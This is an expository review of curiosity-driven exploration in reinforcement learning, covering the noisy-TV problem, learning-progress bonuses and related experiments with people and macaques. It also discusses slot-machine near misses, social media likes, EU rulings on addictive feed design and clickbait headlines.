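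Mavor-Parker and colleagues took inspiration for their method from a theory that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals how uncertain an animal expects its predictions to be. They propose that it signals aleatoric uncertainty, and that this could be tested with a mouse running along a virtual corridor with two reward zones. Responding in one zone would move the mouse to a fixed place, and responding in the other would move it to a random place. As the mouse practises, its acetylcholine level should stay high in the random zone if acetylcholine signals aleatoric uncertainty, but fall in both zones if it signals epistemic uncertainty. They simulated these outcomes but did not test any mice, so their experiments support the method for machines but not yet the claim about brains.

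Jarrett and colleagues remove chance after the event. Suppose a gambler bets that a die will show six, and loses. She couldn't have predicted this, but she can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which explains the loss completely. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain it even afterwards. The agent therefore earns a bonus for outcomes that it can't explain in hindsight:

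1. A generator network receives the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers z that should contain only the part due to chance.
2. A reconstructor network tries to produce the outcome from the state, the action and z. Its error is one part of the bonus.
3. A critic network measures how closely z depends on the state and action. This dependence is the other part of the bonus, and training pushes it down.

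Without the critic, the generator could copy the outcome into z. The reconstructor would never make an error, so the agent would never get a curiosity bonus. With the critic, z for lever B should come to represent how the coin fell, which leaves nothing to explain once the agent knows how the lever works. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weighting, the bonus is at least as large as the divergence between the world and the agent's model, and that it falls to zero at the end of ideal training, provided the networks can represent the world correctly.

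In the small maze, the hindsight agent did as well with each kind of noise as without any. Jarrett and colleagues also made *Montezuma's Revenge* unpredictable by sometimes repeating the agent's last action instead of the one it had chosen. With no extrinsic reward, BYOL-Explore immediately stopped making progress, while the hindsight agent reached most of the rooms. But the method needs two additional networks, and the evidence comes from only three runs per setting in these experiments and one per setting in a wider comparison of ten Atari games.

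The *Bank Heist* results are particularly hard to interpret. Jarrett and colleagues used the score to measure exploration and reported that their agent scored far better than the trapped BYOL-Explore, but in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment, the trapped agent scored higher. A good score in this game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has escaped the trap.

### Rewarding improvement

An agent rewarded for learning progress doesn't need to measure the noise, because its bonus depends on how fast its prediction error falls. The error stays high on static and low on material the agent has fully learned. Since it isn't falling in either case, the agent would receive no bonus.

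Schmidhuber proposed a remedy of this kind in 1991. He defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model that predicts the environment's reactions, and added a second network, the confidence module, which learns to estimate the model's usual error in each situation. In one version, the reward is the module's error estimate before it learns from an experience minus its estimate afterwards. In a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, the system reduced the model's errors on the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than random search. Schmidhuber reports no comparison there with his earlier bonus for prediction error, which should have got stuck on the random reactions.

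He later restated the idea in terms of data compression. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, has the agent store everything it has observed and keep looking for a shorter description of it. The reward is the number of bits that an improved description saves:

$$r^{\text{int}} = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

where L(h) is the length of the description of the whole history h. By this measure a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring. The history of the dark room is already as short as it can be, and the history of the noise can never become shorter.

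Working with robots, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner gave a more local definition in 2007. Their system divides situations into regions and measures progress in each as the average error over an earlier stretch of experience minus the average over a recent one. If it compared errors across regions instead, the agent could watch static for a while, turn to a blank wall and earn a reward for the fall in error without learning anything.

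Learning progress can also miss knowledge that information gain would reward. Suppose a learner starts with even odds that lever B will light the lamp, and the lamp lights on five of the first ten pulls. Its forecast is still 0.5 and its squared error is still 0.25, so by this measure it has made no progress. But it has learned that the lever probably lights the lamp close to half the time.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

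Hou and colleagues developed a version for neural networks called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), citing experiments in which people appeared to track their own progress. It uses a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which predicts how wrong the dynamics model was before its latest update. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program computes ε, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation. (This ε is an error, not the noise in the earlier formula.)
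2. The program stores the observation and action together with ε in a queue of fixed length, and stores the full transition in a separate memory.
3. Once the queue is full, the agent receives the error model's prediction minus ε as its intrinsic reward.
4. Every N steps, the program trains the dynamics model on the stored transitions and the error model on the queue. The errors in the queue come from before this update, so the error model learns what the earlier dynamics model would have got wrong.

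If the earlier model has a squared error of 0.2 and the current one has 0.1, the reward is log 0.2 − log 0.1, or about 0.69. On static, both errors are equally large on average, so the reward averages zero. The reward is negative if the current model does worse than the earlier one.

In the first test, which involved no actions, Hou and colleagues trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 always led to the same image of a 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 and rewarded the two kinds differently until then. EDT, a bonus for observations that are many steps away from anything in the current episode, continued to give higher rewards to the random pairs.

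The next test was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most places in both, with averages of 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. Hou and colleagues write that it also came first in the maze without noise, but they report an average of 1,276 places for EDT there, and LPM's overall average of 1,347.6 across the three versions implies about 1,269.

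Hou and colleagues made a broader comparison using the task with the underpowered car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the percentage each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
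| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT (distance in steps) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME (learned distance between states) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM's performance fell the least when noise was added, but four of the other methods did better than LPM without noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, since the five LPM runs had a spread of ±14.6 points. Subtracting noise did poorly here, unlike in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own experiments. This might reflect the settings as much as the principle, because the method depends strongly on η.

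LPM did best in four of six Atari games. When the idle action produced random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had been the best method in ordinary *Space Invaders*, but its score fell to zero when the photographs were added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM started scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million.

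### What the theorem establishes

Hou and colleagues also prove a relation between the reward and the information gained about the model's parameters:

$$r^{\text{int}} \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\text{IG}$$

where c is a positive constant. Under a further condition, one side is zero exactly when the other is. They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this claim is stronger than the inequality. A lower bound allows a large reward for little information, and it allows one experience to earn less than another that taught the agent less. In the Gaussian case they work out, c is half the number of data points, so the guarantee weakens as data accumulate.

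The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent, with the same spread in every situation. No place or action is then noisier than any other, so there is no noisy TV. The experiments violate this assumption because their noise appears only on one wall or after one action. Hou and colleagues concede that the theorems are difficult to analyse without the assumption and rely on the experiments instead.

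The theorem also calculates the earlier error differently from the algorithm. It averages over all the parameter values that the agent considered possible, while the algorithm estimates the error of the model the agent actually had. This difference matters for the learner that saw five lights in ten pulls, because the evidence ruled out many possible biases without improving the learner's forecast.

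Hou and colleagues use a second theorem to argue that the error model is necessary. It states that comparing directly with one earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. But their proof requires the earlier parameters to fit the data better than the updated ones, which is impossible if the updated parameters are the best fit, as Hou and colleagues recommend. Trained networks only approximate the best fit, so an error model may still make the reward steadier in practice.

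### A long pattern with no use

An agent that resists noise can still learn things that aren't worth knowing. Suppose the television plays a film of 10,000 pictures, each drawn at random from a set of 50, and then repeats it in the same order forever. The film has no bearing on anything else, but an agent with enough memory can learn it. Each picture takes 5.6 bits to specify, so learning the whole film saves about 56,000 bits every time it plays again. Learning which door leads onward in each of the ten rooms takes only 10 bits.

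Even if the agent earns the bonus only once for each bit, a β of 0.1 per bit makes the film worth about 5,600, compared with 1 for opening the vault (ignoring discounting). To make the film worth less than the vault, the designer would have to reduce β below about 1/56,000. All ten doors together would then be worth less than 0.0002, and the bonus would hardly help the agent find the vault.

The film is still a milder problem than static, because its rewards end once the agent has learned it. LPM's logarithm could make those rewards last longer, since halving a tiny error earns the same reward as halving a large one. At the hundred-and-first pull of lever A, the logarithm of the squared error still falls by 0.02, while the information gain is only 0.00007 bits. An endless supply of new films would keep the agent watching under any of these measures of progress.

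During the first showing, however, the agent cannot tell the film from random pictures. It makes no progress until the sequence repeats, and may have stopped watching by then. It would be just as likely to abandon an equally long pattern that led to the vault. Rewarding learning progress therefore favours patterns that yield progress early. This suits Schmidhuber's wish to start with easy lessons, but those patterns are not necessarily the most valuable.

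Schmidhuber explicitly separates interestingness, as he defines it, from external reward. He argues for building it into an agent by assuming that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. This is plausible for gravity, which applies to nearly everything the agent will do. The film is a counterexample, because learning it uses time and memory that the agent could have spent on the doors.

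Ensemble disagreement and the hindsight bonus would also reward watching the film, since both reward whatever the agent has yet to learn. An inverse model might filter the film out, because it plays regardless of what the agent does. It would not do so if the agent had a button that advanced the film by one picture.

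## What drives exploration in humans and monkeys

Psychologists have to infer the bonus that drives a person's exploration from behaviour, because they can't set it as an agent's designer does. Many researchers have assumed that people don't suffer from the noisy TV problem, since they soon stop watching static. If so, learning progress should describe human curiosity better than surprise or novelty does. Until recently, few experiments could test this. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that in most laboratory studies of human exploration, people can reach the reward or the information in one or two choices. Exploration outside the laboratory usually takes many steps, and nothing along the way shows whether the explorer is getting closer.

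### A maze without chance and a maze with it

In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), people searched for a goal many steps away in a maze of images, where the same action in the same place always had the same result. An image stops being surprising once people know which action leads to it, but it can still be novel. Novelty explained their exploration best. The experiment couldn't show whether seeking novelty ever hinders people in pursuing a goal, because in a maze without randomness all the bonuses help people avoid dead ends, and none keeps them from returning to a goal they have found.

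Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore built a maze with a random region. Its 58 non-goal images each have three discs to click. Six form the path to the goals. On each of these six, one disc leads a step forward and another leads to one of two trap images, from which the only way out is back to the start. The fourth image on the path also has a disc that leads at random to one of 50 further images. On each of those 50, one disc always leads back to the path, and the other two lead at random to another of the 50.

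The participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. The experimenters said they could not tell them whether chance played a part. In fact, the path led to the same goal practically every time, with about a one in 100 million chance of ending at either of the others. The experimenters drew the value of that goal at random for each participant. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found 2 francs there, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. Those who found 2 francs had a reason to keep looking, unlike those who found 4, who knew nothing better existed.

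During the first episode, before anyone had found money, people learned to avoid the traps and became more interested in the random images. From the first half of the episode to the second, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about as much.

In the four later episodes, people whose goal was worth less took longer to return to it (a correlation with the goal's value of about −0.49) and spent more of their time among the random images (about −0.54). The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second episode to the fifth. The evidence for this is modest, since the data are only 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one.

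Some of the 4-franc group also kept going back to the random images, although they had nothing to gain. The analysis may understate this, because Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later episodes. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. They may have been inattentive, but people who couldn't stop exploring would have produced the same data.

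Poor knowledge of the maze is an unlikely explanation. After the experiment, participants drew the connections between images from memory, on a sheet that also showed one of the 50 random images and one image that had never appeared. At least 75% got each link on the path right, and 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole path. Of the participants, 28% correctly connected the random image to the fourth image on the path, and nobody connected the new one. Half of that 28% had never experienced that transition, so they seem to have understood that the disc could lead to any image in the region.

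### How far the novelty model can be trusted

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning programs to the participants' clicks to find out which quantity the participants were following. Three programs each had a different intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain), and the fourth had none. They fitted each program to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty program best explained most participants' choices, and the information-gain program came second. Novelty also came first within each of the three groups. The novelty program predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

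The models with an intrinsic reward have 27 free parameters, which is a lot for what they have to explain. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as ways of summarising thousands of clicks with about 30 numbers, not as theories of what goes on in people's heads. The models also let the weights on intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ between the 2-, 3- and 4-franc groups, so they can reproduce the finding that people with more to hope for explore more, but they don't explain it.

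Learning progress was not among the candidates. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion to apply to it too, since learning progress and information gain both vanish with experience. But the two can differ a lot early on, as they did for the coin on lever B. An agent following learning progress might leave the random region almost immediately, because its forecasts of the next image would hardly improve.

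The 2-franc group may also have been searching for a larger reward. Its members knew that two better goals existed, and any of the 150 discs in the random region might have led to one. Someone who had tried 100 of them without success couldn't rule out the other 50. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search made economic sense, but they argue that people searched this region too much, since they could have recognised from its structure that they were learning nothing. The 4-franc group provides better evidence for novelty as a motive in its own right, although the effect was smaller and came from only some of the 17 people.

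The result is still evidence against the belief that people resist noisy TVs. Modirshanechi and colleagues limit the claim to a television with a remote control, which they compare to endless scrolling on social media. People who passively watch static may behave differently.

### Choosing what to learn when nothing is at stake

Evidence for learning progress as a driver of exploration comes mainly from experiments where people choose between activities. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people move freely among several learning activities and considered two signals that might guide their choices, how well they were doing and how fast they were improving. The evidence supports the idea that signals like these keep people from wasting effort on what they can't learn, while still drawing them to difficult things they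 can learn.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) measured learning progress guess by guess. Their 55 adult participants played an online game with three cartoon characters that hid behind a long hedge. Players clicked where they thought a character would reappear, saw where it did, and could switch characters at any time. Correct guesses earned no reward. One character reappeared at widely scattered positions around a spot that rarely moved. Another stayed close to its spot, which moved often. The third was intermediate in both respects. The game ended once any character had hidden 35 times, which took 74 guesses on average.

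Poli and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player to estimate how far off the player's predictions were. They defined current learning progress as the previous error minus the latest one. When progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the player would switch characters were about 12% lower. The current character's novelty had no significant effect on whether players switched, but novelty mattered more when they chose which character to try next. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for the same advantage in expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

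Players' errors fell over time for the volatile and intermediate characters but not for the noisiest one, which they also liked least. This looks like resistance to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent is drawn to noise it can't learn to predict. However, the evidence is what players said afterwards, and they may not have avoided the character they disliked.

The measure of progress is also crude. When outcomes are random, a lucky guess after a bad one counts as progress, even though the player has learned nothing. People who stay after a close guess and leave after one that is far off would therefore appear to be following learning progress. Averaging over more guesses would reduce this problem, but players made only 74 guesses, spread over three characters.

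In an earlier experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), which Poli and colleagues describe, participants could choose among 64 games of varying difficulty and reported how much they were improving. Their reports did not predict what they played next. They tended to move from easier games to harder ones and to prefer games they hadn't tried. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of their own progress, so their actual progress could still affect their choices even if their self-reports don't reflect it.

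The disagreement is partly about what learning progress means. *The Curious U*, a review of theories linking knowledge to curiosity, notes that the theory has no standard way to compute it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a formula Poli and colleagues later promoted may be suboptimal, and that a change in either direction should count as progress. The difference would matter in the hedge game when a character moves to a new spot and the player's errors jump. Ordinary learning progress would turn negative and give the player a reason to leave just when there is something new to learn, whereas its absolute value would give the player a reason to stay. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to separate the versions.

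### Infants, macaques and moderate surprise

Infants can't choose between games, but researchers can measure when they look away. In *The Goldilocks effect* (2012), Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin showed infants sequences of objects and found that they were more likely to look away when the next event was highly predictable or highly unexpected than when it was moderately surprising. A surprise bonus would predict that infants look away from highly predictable events, but not from highly unexpected ones.

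In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) gave five male rhesus macaques a version of the same task. Three boxes on a screen each hid a coloured shape, and every 1.5 seconds one shape popped up and went back in. The monkeys watched 80 sequences, some nearly regular and some erratic, while a camera tracked their eyes. They received a drop of water each time a shape appeared, wherever they were looking. Wu and colleagues calculated how surprising each appearance was from how often each shape had appeared so far in the sequence, starting from the assumption that all three were equally likely.

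The monkeys turned to the active shape fastest when its appearance was moderately surprising. They were more likely to look away after very predictable or very surprising events than after moderately surprising ones, but the evidence for the increase after very surprising events is weaker. In the journal article, the curvature of this U-shaped pattern was only just significant (p = 0.04) after controlling for factors such as repetition and the distance between consecutive shapes. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Wu and colleagues found no significant curvature with such controls, which they attributed to having too few highly surprising events. The reaction-time pattern was more robust in both versions.

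The monkeys' behaviour also seemed to depend mostly on how often each shape had appeared, whereas the infants' depended more on which shape tended to follow which. Wu and colleagues caution against reading this as a difference between species, because their monkeys had long practice at tasks in which only overall frequencies mattered.

Looking may also have several causes at once. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) let monkeys look for cues about an upcoming reward, without rewarding any particular pattern of eye movements. The monkeys looked partly to reduce uncertainty and partly because cues that predicted a reward were attractive in themselves. The same mix of motives complicates the gambling experiments with animals. Looking also doesn't always lead to action. In several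 studies, adult monkeys looked longer at an unexpected event but then didn't search in the right place.

Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, tested whether monkeys would act to produce moderate uncertainty. They adapted the hedge game for eleven adult Japanese macaques, which received no food or drink for playing. Touching either of two buttons made a puppet pop up twice from behind a hedge. One puppet appeared close to a fixed place. The medium-noise puppet's positions were more scattered, around a place that moved after every five presses. A third puppet, used only in the second experiment, appeared at random anywhere along the hedge.

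Monkeys often favour a colour or a side, so a preference for one button proves little by itself. Iki and colleagues therefore ran the same sessions with only the sounds and no puppet, and measured how much the monkeys' choices shifted when the puppet appeared.

| Comparison | Monkeys analysed | Medium noise chosen, no puppet | Medium noise chosen, puppet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium against low noise | 8 | 47.5% | 57.1% |
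| Medium against high noise | 5 | 46.4% | 59.9% |

Both shifts were statistically significant but modest. In the second experiment, the estimated preference in the puppet sessions was 58.2% (95% confidence interval 40.6% to 74.0%), so these sessions don't establish a preference without comparison to the baseline. The speed of the monkeys' responses is stronger evidence. When they pressed the same button twice in a row, they took about half as long to return to the medium-noise button as to the low-noise one. In the second experiment, they took about three times as long to return to the high-noise button as to the medium-noise one. Without the puppet, neither difference was significant.

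The comparison with high noise is the more informative one, because both surprise and the novelty of the puppet's positions should have favoured the random puppet. It rests on five animals because the other six lost interest too soon to be analysed, although Kyoto University's *Gaming monkeys' curiosity* quotes Iki as surprised that some monkeys played nearly 100 trials without a reward.

However, moderate uncertainty isn't quite the same as learning progress. If the monkeys were following their own progress, their preference should have changed as they got to know the puppets. Iki and colleagues found no difference between the first five free choices and the last five, but they could easily have missed one with so few choices.

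### What might reconcile the findings

The human experiments differ in at least three ways: whether there is a prize to find, how many steps the search takes, and what counts as novel. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because people also overvalue novelty when a single choice is enough. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that gave a reward half the time or a new one from a context where rewards were rare. They chose the new option in more than 40% of trials, although it gave a reward only 20% of the time. Whether there is a prize to find seems to matter more than the number of steps. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether people looking for a reward have the same motives as people exploring without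 one.

Novelty also means different things in these studies. Modirshanechi and colleagues measured the novelty of each picture. Poli and colleagues measured the novelty of each character, which falls with every round spent playing with it, wherever it appears. If Poli and colleagues had measured the novelty of each character's positions instead, the noisiest character would probably have scored highest, even though it was the least popular. If Modirshanechi and colleagues had treated the random region as one activity, its novelty would have faded as people spent time there. People may well seek new activities in both settings but new pictures only when a picture might lead to a prize.

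Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, propose a more general explanation. They ask what a learner with limited time should study in order to respond correctly to things it will meet later. Suppose the learner has met item k on h occasions, and its confidence of responding correctly is

$$c_k = 1 - e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$$

where γ is how quickly the item can be learned. If p is the probability of meeting the item in future, the value of everything the learner knows is the sum of p × c over all items. One more encounter with item k then increases this value at the rate

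$$\Omega_k = \gamma_k\, p_k\, e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$$

which Dubey and Griffiths identify with curiosity about the item. The result depends on how p is related to past encounters. If every item is equally likely to come up, curiosity is highest for items the learner has never met. If the items it has met often are also the ones it will meet again, p is proportional to h and curiosity follows h·e^(−γh). This peaks at h = 1/γ, where confidence is about 63%. Novel items are then unattractive because they will probably never matter, and thoroughly familiar ones because little is left to learn.

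The formula also accounts for the shift from easy tasks to hard ones. If all items are equally likely to appear and the learner has encountered each one h times, curiosity is highest where γ = 1/h, so the item that arouses the most curiosity becomes harder as experience grows.

Dubey and Griffiths tested the central prediction with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated how confident they were of each answer, and could then wait ten seconds to see it. They knew that ten of the questions would come up again and that they would earn eight cents for each one they got right. The only difference between the groups was that one was told the ten would be drawn at random, and the other that questions they were confident about were more likely to return. Among the 253 people analyzed, those in the first group revealed answers less often the more confident they were, while those in the second did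 so most often when they were moderately confident.

In a second experiment, 209 people practised unlocking boxes with sequences of one, three or six key presses. They used most of their guesses on the medium sequences. With more practice beforehand, or an 80% chance that the hard sequences would decide the bonus, they used most of them on the hard ones. In both experiments, people could use the information to earn money, so this was not curiosity on the narrow definition. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately do not distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic motives.

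Their analysis fits part of the conflict well. In the random region, each of the 50 images is equally likely to come up next, however often it has appeared before, so unfamiliar images should attract people. In the hedge game, players will mostly meet the character they decide to continue with again, which is closer to the second case. But the analysis doesn't explain why the 2-franc group kept returning. Nobody can learn to predict the next random image, so γ for that question is zero, and curiosity about it should be zero too. Someone who had recognised this would have stopped looking for a pattern and stayed only for the images or the chance of a prize.

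### An experiment that could decide

No study has yet compared novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress in the same people, with and without a prize. A study could do this with only a few changes to the maze of Modirshanechi and colleagues, replacing its one side region with three: one with 50 pictures in random order, one with 50 pictures in a fixed repeating order, and one with two pictures in random order. If people spent equal time in each region, the four motives would predict different patterns of interest.

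| Motive | 50 pictures, random order | 50 pictures, fixed order | Two pictures, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of pictures | High and lasting | Equally high and lasting | 4.6 bits lower |
| Surprise | Settles at 5.6 bits | Falls to zero | Settles at 1 bit |
| Information gain | Fades slowly | Fades sooner | Fades soonest |
| Learning progress | Little at any time | Rises once the order repeats, then fades | Little at any time |

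Half the participants would search for goals of different values, as before. The others would receive a fixed fee for a fixed time and know that the maze contained no prizes. If the fixed-fee group also kept returning to both large regions, novelty would motivate people even without a prize to find, and they would be vulnerable to at least one kind of noisy TV. If the fixed-fee group stayed in the fixed sequence until they had learned it and then moved on, while the prize group continued to search the random pictures, the attraction that Modirshanechi and colleagues found would depend on searching for a prize. The sessions would have to be long enough for people to learn a sequence of 50 pictures, or the experiment could not detect an effect of learning progress.

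## Gambling, endless feeds and clickbait as human noisy TVs

Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that the pull of the random pictures in their maze may help explain why people overuse social media. Slot machines and teasing headlines look like similar cases. Any of these would be a true noisy TV for people only if it met three conditions:

- people can't learn to predict the outcomes;
- the outcomes bring no other reward, such as money or approval;
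- people keep coming back anyway.

The absence of other rewards is the hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory. Someone who keeps pulling a lever because it sometimes pays is learning from extrinsic reward, which does not require curiosity.

### Slot machines and near misses

A slot machine pays on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning the number of plays before a win varies unpredictably around an average. If each spin wins with probability 1/6, a win takes six spins on average, but after ten losses the chance on the next spin is still 1/6. The average surprise therefore stays at 0.65 bits per spin, even for a player who knows the odds.

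This schedule can keep people playing even without curiosity. At these odds, ten losses in a row happen 16% of the time, so players can't easily tell when a machine has stopped paying. A run of losses has to reach 26 before its probability falls below 1%. But variable payment doesn't explain why people play machines they know will cost them money on average.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, studied one possible reason. Their simplified slot machine had two reels with the same six pictures. Either the player or the computer picked a picture on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on it. The right reel stopped on the chosen picture on a sixth of spins, one position away (a near miss) on a third, and further away on the remaining half.

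Forty volunteers rated how pleased they were with each result and how much they wanted to keep playing. Near misses pleased them less than other losses. Near misses also made them want to continue more, but only when they had picked the picture themselves. Most of this effect came from spins in which the picture passed through the winning line and stopped just beyond it. In a second group of 15 people, brain scans showed that near misses activated parts of the striatum and insula that also responded to wins.

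Surprise, novelty and information gain can't explain why it mattered who picked the picture, because the probabilities were the same either way. Clark and colleagues suggest that players take a near miss as evidence of growing skill. That inference would be right in target practice, where someone who narrowly misses is probably improving. On a slot machine, a near miss leaves the chance of winning the next spin at 1/6, so it is a false sign of learning progress, like the lucky guesses that counted as progress in the hedge game.

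The ratings measure a wish to play, not actual play. However, Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which people persisted longest when about 30% of spins were near misses, rather than 15% or 45%. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* (2022) lists several later studies in which near misses both frustrated and motivated players. Players in Clark and colleagues' task either won money or won nothing, so they had no losses to chase. Outside the laboratory, chasing losses is characteristic of problem gambling, and a person who does it is still playing for money.

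### Posting for likes

Feeds resemble slot machines in their unpredictability. Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that people who scroll don't know whether or when the next interesting item will appear. Finding out takes almost no effort, because infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the end and autoplay starts the next video by itself.

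The reward from scrolling is hard to measure, but the reward from posting is easier, because anyone can count likes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They modelled each user as an animal that decides how long to wait before pressing a lever again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting delays the next likes. A simple cost with both properties is

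$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar R\,\tau$$

where τ is the wait between posts, C is the effort of posting and R̄ is the average reward per unit of time. The cost is lowest at τ = √(C/R̄), so a user whose likes come in four times as fast should wait half as long.

On Instagram, the wait between posts fell by 0.34% for each 1% rise in the estimated reward rate, somewhat less than the 0.5% this formula implies. People posted about eight hours sooner when the rate was high than when it was low. The learning model fit about 70% of users better than a model in which likes had no effect.

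Lindström and colleagues also tested whether likes cause people to post sooner. In their experiment, 176 participants posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that supposedly came from other users. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. On average, participants waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. People therefore post partly for approval, which is a reward in its own right, although the study doesn't rule out other motives such as self-expression.

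Habit also seems to play a part. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace regardless of the response, and they fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People who posted more often relied more on the habitual component, though the relationship was weak.

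That component detects repetition, which can have causes other than habit. Someone who posts on the train every morning because they have time then would also post at a steady pace. But likes had an effect too. People tended to post again sooner after an unexpectedly popular post, and none of the models without reward learning reproduced this.

### Scrolling and the regulators

Neither study measured scrolling, which is closer to watching television. Posts rarely repeat, so a novelty bonus for each post would hardly fade. But a feed is much less random than static. A user can learn which accounts are worth reading, and a post may contain a friend's news or a useful fact. The platform also selects posts that the user will probably enjoy. Long sessions are weak evidence of strong curiosity, since people can become more bored as they switch between videos.

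Regulators have focused on the harm that feeds may do. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission argued the app "rewards" people with new content as they scroll and could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them. The Commission's proposed changes, quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, included disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system.

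In July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram too. Stanciuc reported in *EU* (2026) that their owner, Meta, would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. According to Isola, the Commission had opened proceedings in February against the shopping platform Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for activity.

These cases concern a platform's legal duty to assess and limit risks, so they don't depend on which motive keeps people scrolling. The Commission's phrase "autopilot mode" fits habit better than curiosity, because a person on autopilot isn't wondering what comes next. Points differ from both habit and curiosity because they are an extrinsic reward that the platform supplies.

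### Headlines that hold something back

A clickbait headline creates a small uncertainty that one click should remove. Upworthy, an American publisher known for such headlines, routinely tested several versions of a headline by randomly assigning visitors to see one of them. Its archive contains 32,487 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, according to *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023).

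Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, used the archive to find out when withholding information stops working. Of nine earlier results they list, three favoured plain summaries, two favoured headlines that withheld something, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the earlier studies had sorted headlines into two types, so they scored headlines on a scale of concreteness instead. They took each word's rating, up to 5, from an existing dictionary, in which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. Names of people, places and organisations always scored 5, and a headline's score was the average of its words' ratings. These scores correlated at 0.61 with people's own ratings of whole headlines.

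They then compared headlines for the same story with the same image, in 8,977 tests. In their fitted model, making a headline two standard deviations more concrete changes the log-odds of a click by

$$0.168 - 0.058\,m$$

where m is the average concreteness of the headlines in that test. The effect changes sign at about 2.9. It was reliably positive only where m was below 2.58, which covered 8.7% of tests, and reliably negative where m was above 3.06, which covered 50.9%. Upworthy's writers could therefore usually gain clicks by saying less, but their vaguest headlines lost clicks by saying too little.

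The differences were small. At the vague extreme, the model predicts that 0.91% of viewers would click on a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% on a vaguer one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one, a difference of about one click per 900 viewers. The audience may also have been unusual, since people who visited Upworthy probably liked this kind of headline more than most people do.

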